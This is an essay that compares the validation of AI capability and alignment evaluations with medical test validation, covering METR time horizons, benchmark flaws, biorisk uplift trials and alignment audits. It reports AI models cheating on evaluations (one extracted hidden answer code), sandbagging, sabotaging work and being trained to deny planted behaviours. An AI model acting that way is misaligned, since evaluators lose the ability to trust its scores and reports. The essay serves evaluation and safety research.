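A laboratory reports numbers only within the range in which it has checked the assay against known concentrations. If a patient's sample is too concentrated, staff can dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor. If the sample is still too concentrated at the greatest dilution they have checked, they report only that the value exceeds the upper limit.

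On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person an estimated eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. The strongest models now pass many of these long tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate their limit. A medical lab can dilute a sample that is too concentrated to measure and multiply the result by the dilution factor, but AI testers have no equivalent. They could handicap a model by taking away its tools, but they wouldn't know what to multiply its score by.

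The March post on METR's methods shows what happens near the edge of the range. METR uses this model of success:

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *t* equals *h*. METR's estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. As an experiment, METR then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to nine hours, even though the model's results had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. An assay whose reading fell when staff added more of the substance would fail its range check.

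METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. It had also just corrected a fitting mistake that made some curves too shallow, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modeling decisions, and most of the alternatives gave results within its published intervals.

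Trueness is harder to establish than range. Laboratories can check a test against reference material with a certified concentration, but no agent has a certified time horizon. METR's nearest equivalent is the time that people take on each task, and those times are uncertain. Of the 31 longest tasks, METR had timed people on only five, and it estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than estimated, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One method of correcting for this noise would lower the time horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

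### Interference from cheating and leaked answers

Burst red blood cells, bile pigment or fat in a blood sample can alter an assay's reading. In an interference study, the laboratory adds a large amount of one of these to a sample, then reduces the amount until the reading is valid again, to find how much the assay can tolerate. AI evaluators could do something similar by planting a shortcut in a task, such as a readable copy of the answer, and measuring how much it raises the score.

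In June, METR (2026) found that cheating made its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. By "cheating" METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software, and its time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

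| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the interval in the second row is more than five years of full-time work because, after discarding the cheating, METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. If testers instead count cheating as failure, they treat a model that took a shortcut as though it couldn't have solved the task honestly. If they count it as success, they credit the model with a different skill from the one they meant to measure. In a cybersecurity evaluation, though, breaking into the scoring system may be part of the skill being tested, so whether cheating is interference depends on the context of use.

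METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged instead from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and it also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. (A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is harder to check for than a copied answer.)

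Leaked answers are another source of interference. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. METR checked for leaks by recalculating its results without the public tasks. For most models the time horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of these tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at one type of task common in the public set, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

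### Elicitation as sample handling

A blood sample left too long in a warm van can give a wrong reading even on an instrument that works perfectly. Poor elicitation can likewise make an AI evaluation misleading, as it did when GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. To guard against such errors, METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses the supporting software and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the main set, so it doesn't tune the set-up on the tasks that produce the score.

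The supporting software, called a *harness*, passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

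OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's next flagship model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the Provider Adapter, its best score was 99.9%, and it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning.

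Reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW itself had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, but for different purposes. A buyer comparing models needs the same harness for all of them, so 62.7% is the relevant figure. A developer checking whether a model could be dangerous needs to find the most it can do, and 99.9% is closer to that. Laboratories can avoid this conflict because one written procedure for collecting blood suits nearly every patient. A harness that suits one AI model may work badly for another, and a better harness may appear after the test. Testers should therefore treat a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation as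 a lower bound on the model's capability, and report how hard they tried to raise it. Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, developers should describe their elicitation in detail and disclose which safeguards were active during the test, since safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Defective tasks can distort a benchmark's scores, much as a defective batch of reagent can spoil a laboratory's readings. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems from software projects and checks the fixes with hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests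 that reject correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken because they are too strict, too vague or misleading. If none of those tasks could be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a model that scored higher would probably have seen the answers. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

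Overly strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors may not cancel. OpenAI notes that such flaws matter for safety as well as rankings, because it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Benchmark designers can catch some faults by checking that the official solution to each task passes its tests. To find tests that are too strict, they need several different correct solutions, since a test written around the official one may reject the others.

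Many evaluations have no simple test of correctness, so a second AI model grades the answers. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) write in *Eval Factsheets* that expert human judges are authoritative but slow and expensive, while AI judges are cheap but can inherit biases from their training data. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or with other automated ones.

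Even a fairly good grader can distort low scores. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones (figures again invented). In the 50-task example, the agent without the skill truly passes 4% of the tasks, so its measured score will average 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 5%, or 8.4%. The limit of blank then rises from 8.6% to about 15%, and a score of 10% is no longer evidence of the skill. High scores change much less in proportion. A true pass rate of 60% appears as 56%.

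If testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct the average with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. A measured score of 10% becomes (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5.9%. Testers have to estimate the grader's two error rates from answers that experts have marked, and small samples make the correction unreliable. If the grader accepts five of 100 answers that experts marked incorrect, its true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The measured score of an agent without the skill could then average from about 6% to 14%.

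## Does the score track the danger it stands for?

An evaluation can give consistent scores that have little to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a model may reliably answer questions about viruses correctly but be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Medical researchers look for this kind of gap when they study clinical validity.

### Comparing a test with the truth

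In the standard design, researchers give the same people both the new test and the reference standard, as in the strep example. They recruit the kind of people doctors would test in practice, and they leave little time between the two tests so the disease doesn't change. They also fix the threshold for a positive result before seeing the data, because picking the best threshold afterwards makes a test look better than it is.

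The person reading one test should not know the result of the other. A technician who knows that the culture grew strep will look harder for a faint line on the test strip, and a pathologist who knows that a scan was positive may call an ambiguous slide cancerous. Either bias makes the tests agree more often without making the new one more accurate.

A test that does well on its developer's own data may do worse in an independent comparison. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) cite a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation and then missed 67% of cases. They think AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, because researchers rarely check them against the outcomes the scores are supposed to predict.

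### Defects in the reference standard

The reference standard may itself be wrong, which makes a more accurate test look worse than it is and a test with the same errors look better. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 people, that 200 of them have strep, and that the culture misses 40 of those infections (all figures in this part are invented). A perfect new test would flag all 200, but the researchers would count 40 of those results as false alarms. Its measured specificity would be 95% (800 of 840) instead of 100%. If the new test missed the same 40 infections as the culture, perhaps because both need a lot of bacteria on the swab, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, although it would really detect 80% of infections.

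Another defect, *verification bias*, arises when researchers apply the reference standard mainly to people who test positive, as often happens when that standard is a biopsy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a cancer, and the test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors take a biopsy from all 170 people who tested positive but from only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative. They will find about two of the 20 cancers that the test missed, so its sensitivity will seem to be 80 of 82, or 98%, when it is really 80%, and its specificity will seem to be 47% when it is really 90%. If the doctors chose the tenth at random, the researchers can correct both figures by counting each person who tested negative and had a biopsy ten times. They can't make this correction if nobody who tested negative had a biopsy, as in cancer screening.

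*Incorporation bias* occurs when the test under study is part of the reference standard. If a panel of doctors diagnoses heart failure partly from a blood marker, and researchers then compare the marker with the panel's diagnoses, they are partly comparing the marker with itself.

### What doctors do without a reference standard

Many diseases have no single reliable reference standard. One way researchers handle this is to combine imperfect tests into a *composite reference standard*, using a rule they fix in advance. For example, they might count a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test is positive. This rule misses fewer cases than either test alone, but it also includes the false positives from both.

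An expert panel can review each patient's whole record and agree on a diagnosis. Experts can weigh evidence that no fixed rule anticipated, but a confident member may sway the others, so researchers usually ask for separate opinions first. Researchers can also wait to see who falls ill, since a cancer that the test missed will usually grow and cause symptoms. This is slow, and some of the cancers they find will have started after the test.

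A *latent class model* estimates each patient's unknown true state from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Three tests, each positive or negative, can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of patients with each pattern must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people with the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Researchers can therefore solve for all of them. Two tests would give only three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few. The simplest form of the method assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. If two tests both miss mild cases, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

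### Substitutes for a confirmed case

For most catastrophic capabilities, AI evaluators have no confirmed cases. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a database of plots to gauge how often attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons succeed. Of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to its use and none caused 100 or more casualties. Even a complete record of plots would not show which AI models could have made one succeed. A latent class model wouldn't help much either, because it needs results from several independent evaluations on many AI models.

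Evaluators have four main substitutes. The pairings with medical methods are original here.

| Substitute | Nearest medical method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled uplift trial | Randomised trial | Measures what people can do with AI that they couldn't do without it | Slow and costly, and relies on harmless stand-in tasks |
| Expert red-teaming | Expert panel | Experts can pursue problems that nobody foresaw | Usually has no comparison group |
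| Planted-case models | Sample with a known amount of a substance added | Researchers know the true state | A planted fault may differ from a natural one |
| Incidents after release | Follow-up | Real outcomes | The harm has already happened, and no incident may mean only that nobody tried |

*Uplift* is how much better people do with AI than they could without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes controlled studies as comparing people who use AI with people who use existing tools such as internet search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes also having the AI do the tasks alone, to find out whether users add anything to its answers.

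Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a safer task instead. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by requiring that it explain more than 25% of the variation. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5. Researchers still could not check whether the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

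In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful help out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercise normally stops once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it, or could have found it with a search engine. Experts may also disagree about how dangerous the content is. In Gupta and colleagues' study, specialists rated plans for a biological attack that non-experts had written with a model's help. Technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues had set a threshold of 4% from the historical record and compared it with the lower of the two ratings, so the plans passed as safe on this criterion. The average of the two would have exceeded it. (The plans also fell short on the study's main criterion, which doesn't depend on that choice.)

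### Written tests of biology

Biology is the best test case because it has both written benchmarks and trials with people. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 15 tries with four statements and once in 1,023 with ten. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

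Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the newest published scores. It compares the company's Beam model with 12 other open models, which anyone can download, on the 107 questions that need no images. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, against 21.1% for experts. With 107 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but they clearly outscored the experts. The comparison did not include closed models such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. On a companion test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference figure of 31% for experts.

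Another benchmark in the same report, World-Class Biology, has free-form answers, and a jury of three AI models decided which were correct. All three were also among the models tested. This resembles incorporation bias, although the jury used expert-written answer guides, which should limit the effect.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Epoch AI examined what such scores show about danger. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence of evaluating biological risk.

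Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other common benchmarks. Many questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, resemble a science quiz. ProtocolQA uses published laboratory procedures with artificial errors inserted, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Epoch AI also thinks that a model with low scores on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, but that high scores don't establish that a model is dangerous.

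Other evaluations were hard to judge because the companies disclosed so little. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon and defined significant additional risk as five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain how a score could exceed 100%. According to Gupta and colleagues, the trial had eight to ten people in each group and measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4.

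Epoch AI also notes that the evaluations barely covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics regard as the real obstacles. It concludes that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they couldn't rule it out either. It thinks answering the sceptics would probably take trials in real laboratories.

### A trial in a real laboratory

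In an early attempt, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five worked with AI and five without, too few to settle much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions or teaching.

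The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants knew which tools they had, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before assessment. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over it.

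Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another and a group that leads early will tend to lead later.

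Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also decided, after seeing the data, to combine the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

The trial was too small because fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rate of 6.6%, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying, then checking whether the whole interval around the estimate lies below it. Their example is a fivefold uplift, which Hong and colleagues' interval for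 the main measure excludes. But the interval does not exclude a rise from 6.6% to 17%, and nobody has agreed how much uplift is too much.

### Why the benchmarks and the laboratory disagree

The trial doesn't establish that the benchmarks gave a false alarm, even though the mid-2025 models had already beaten experts on written tests. It measured novices' hands-on performance, whereas the benchmark scores came from models answering questions that experts had written. A model could give valuable help to a trained virologist without helping a beginner enough to succeed, and the trial included no trained virologists.

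Novices also get less out of a model than it can offer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On a broader test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, but models working alone scored 49.2%. The headline figure, "4.16 times" more accurate with AI, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. In one design exercise where every participant received the key scientific paper, AI gave no advantage.

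*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues offer similar explanations. Their novices may not have known enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. For the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show someone how to handle cells.

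The trial is also a limited guide to present danger. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only on day 28, so participants relied on older models for much of the study, and later models are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. Both choices could have made success look easier than it would be in reality.

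Verification bias is another problem. Hong and colleagues chose models for their high benchmark scores, so they applied their reference standard only to models that had already tested positive. Epoch AI's view that a low score indicates low risk is plausible, but testing it would require a laboratory trial with models that scored badly, and developers have little reason to pay for one.

### Newer trials on paper

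Two later trials had participants write plans rather than do laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to plan attacks in fictional scenarios, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised an earlier one.

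The results include a small check on a common shortcut, which is to have experts judge whether a model's instructions are as good as an expert's. The researchers set their threshold for concern at 10% of ratings reaching expert level. All four domains exceeded it, with 19% for biological weapons, 26% for nuclear, 68% for radiological and 69% for chemical. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, so if uplift is the reference standard, the shortcut flagged four domains and was right about one. A stricter threshold wouldn't have separated the chemical and radiological plans, because their ratings were almost identical. But four domains is a very small sample, and the reference standard is itself expert opinion about plans that nobody carried out.

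Reflection AI ran the newest trial as part of its Beam report. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using another company's model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of them scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's total score. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it had no internet-only group, so it could only compare the two models with each other. Because nearly everyone scored zero, the trial also couldn't detect small differences. Beam refuses most high-risk biology requests, which may have lowered its users' scores too. Even so, these results contrast sharply with Beam's performance on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on which it scored more than twice as high as the experts.

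Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Evaluators could then estimate each new model's uplift from its scores and save trials with people for spot checks. To fit the regression, researchers would need to measure uplift for many models, strong and weak, in trials with the same tasks and the same kind of participants. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among three companies' models, so their trial provides a single data point.

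## Do evaluations that catch obvious cases catch borderline ones?

Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a test can look better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. One example was the carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) test for colon cancer, which measures a protein that many tumours release into the blood. It separated patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers well, but then disappointed doctors in practice. Lijmer and colleagues list it among the tests that spread before anyone had evaluated them properly.

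Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood from 956 older people in an Australian town and followed them for four years. Of the 44 people who tested positive, six died of cancers associated with CEA, and a later examination found hidden cancers in two more. Among the 912 who tested negative, 18 developed such cancers. The test therefore flagged eight of the 26 known cancers, or 31%, although some tumours may not have existed when people gave blood. Fifteen of the 44 people who tested positive were heavy smokers. Stevens and colleagues concluded that screening with CEA alone should wait for a better test.

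Later estimates vary with the patients studied. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer* reports sensitivities of 30% to 39% for the blood test in three studies, and *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* gives a pooled sensitivity of 53%. That review rated 40% of its 151 studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

The Galleri blood test, which looks for signs of many cancers at once, is a newer example. In a case-control study published in 2021, in which researchers recruited people with known cancer and a separate group without it, sensitivity climbed steeply from stage I, when a tumour is small and local, to stage IV, when it has spread. Screening is meant to find the early stages, so the average over all stages says little about how well the test would screen. (Researchers have since run a randomised screening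 trial.)

### Why the case mix matters

A test's measured accuracy depends on the *case mix*, the mix of severe, mild and borderline cases, and of easy and confusable non-cases, that researchers try it on. Medical statisticians call this the *spectrum effect* or *spectrum bias*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a disease such as diabetes, which doctors define by a threshold on a continuous scale. Every measurement contains some error, which rarely matters for someone far from the threshold but can easily put a person near it on the wrong side.

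One simulation compared two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When many people had values near the threshold, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. A case-control study can create that separation artificially by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

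Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an invented test for bacterial throat and nose infections. In one study, researchers compare 40 infected hospital patients with 60 people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In another, they test the general population and find a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

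The effect can also be large in real tests. In one study of an exercise test for heart disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure, but by only 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which studies of women with symptoms reported accuracy 14 times higher than other studies. That figure presumably compares odds, since a percentage could not rise so far. But in a review of 23 meta-analyses cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, only about a third showed a significant link between a test's accuracy and how common the disease was.

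A test's performance can also vary between groups without misleading doctors about what a result means. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests. They reserve the word "bias" for variation that changes the likelihood ratio, because only that variation makes the same result justify different conclusions in different groups.

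### How much the mix can change a result

Suppose that a test catches 95% of overt cases, 70% of moderate ones and 30% of borderline ones (invented figures). Its overall sensitivity is the average of these three figures, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

| Kind of case | Sensitivity | Share in validation study | Share in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Moderate | 70% | 15% | 30% |
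| Borderline | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **88%** | **48.5%** |

The same test catches 88% of cases in the study and fewer than half in practice. A larger study with the same mix of cases wouldn't fix this. With 1,000 cases, the researchers would report a 95% interval of about 86% to 90%, which is narrow but far above the share the test catches in practice.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of case, so that others can apply their own mix, but this requires enough borderline cases. A study of 200 cases with this validation mix has only ten borderline ones. If the test catches three of them, its true sensitivity for borderline cases could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Lijmer and colleagues describe schemes that widen the mix in steps. Researchers start with sick and healthy people, then add other forms of the disease,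 and finally test a group that closely resembles the intended patients.

An AI evaluation can have the same problem. If developers show that a biology benchmark separates their strongest model from one several years old, that is like showing that a medical test separates patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers. The hardest models to classify are those close to the threshold for extra safeguards.

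### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure sensitivity directly with planted-case models because they know which fault each model has. These models are most useful for testing *alignment audits*, which are open-ended searches for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours across them, including flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

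The researchers trained some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour, and others on invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them to deny it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models.

An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which generated many varied fragments of text for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

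These averages combine very different kinds of case. With chat alone, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker denial training. On models trained on conversations with the stronger denial training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that validated the tool only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated its performance on the harder ones.

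Sheshadri and colleagues included no fault-free models among the 56 and told the agent that there was a planted behaviour to find. Their success rates therefore resemble sensitivity, but the experiment can't show how often the agent would report a fault in a fault-free model.

Earlier work at Anthropic by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had a similar pattern of failures. It tested three agents. The first looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. The second searched broadly for bad behaviour and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review its transcripts. The third wrote evaluations for behaviours that researchers specified. Its evaluations separated models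 with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, one on examples of blatant sabotage and two on examples meant to be subtle, and added two models without the fault. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he identified all five models correctly.

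In its summary, the automated auditor identified only the blatant saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two models in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. Even the two "subtle" models sometimes sabotaged work openly, so the experiment did not include a truly borderline case. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to find.

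### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Results from planted faults apply to ordinary models only if planted faults resemble natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a reason to doubt that they do. They studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects and compared each model's internal activity before and after that training while it read unrelated web text. The difference revealed the subject of the training. In a model trained to like cats, for example, it corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

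An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to data that was all about one thing. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to plant. Any audit method that examines a model's internal activity may therefore do better on planted faults than on faults from ordinary training, which uses much more varied data.

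Planted faults can also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the behaviour, and models with accidental faults may not have had such training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to underperform on tests. They think this direct training may make the fault harder to detect than an accidental one, partly because the model doesn't reason about underperforming in writing. But they also think further training may recover the hidden ability more easily in planted cases than in accidental ones.

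Planted faults differ from natural ones in several ways, not all of which make them easier to detect. The training that plants them can also introduce unintended defects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught many of their models to write the user's next message as well as their own. This happened in 20.3% of sampled transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger denial training. They retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In a medical study, the equivalent would be a contaminated batch of samples that made the positives recognisable by the contamination instead of the disease.

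The best check would use a fault that arose naturally in a model and that investigators later confirmed. Evaluators could run their audits on a saved copy of that model, provided they had not designed the audits with the fault in mind.

### Plotting detection against the strength of the fault

Most of these experiments test whether an audit finds a given kind of fault, without varying the fault's strength. The proposal to borrow mutation testing from programmers would add a *sensitivity curve*, which plots the detection rate against the strength of the planted fault.

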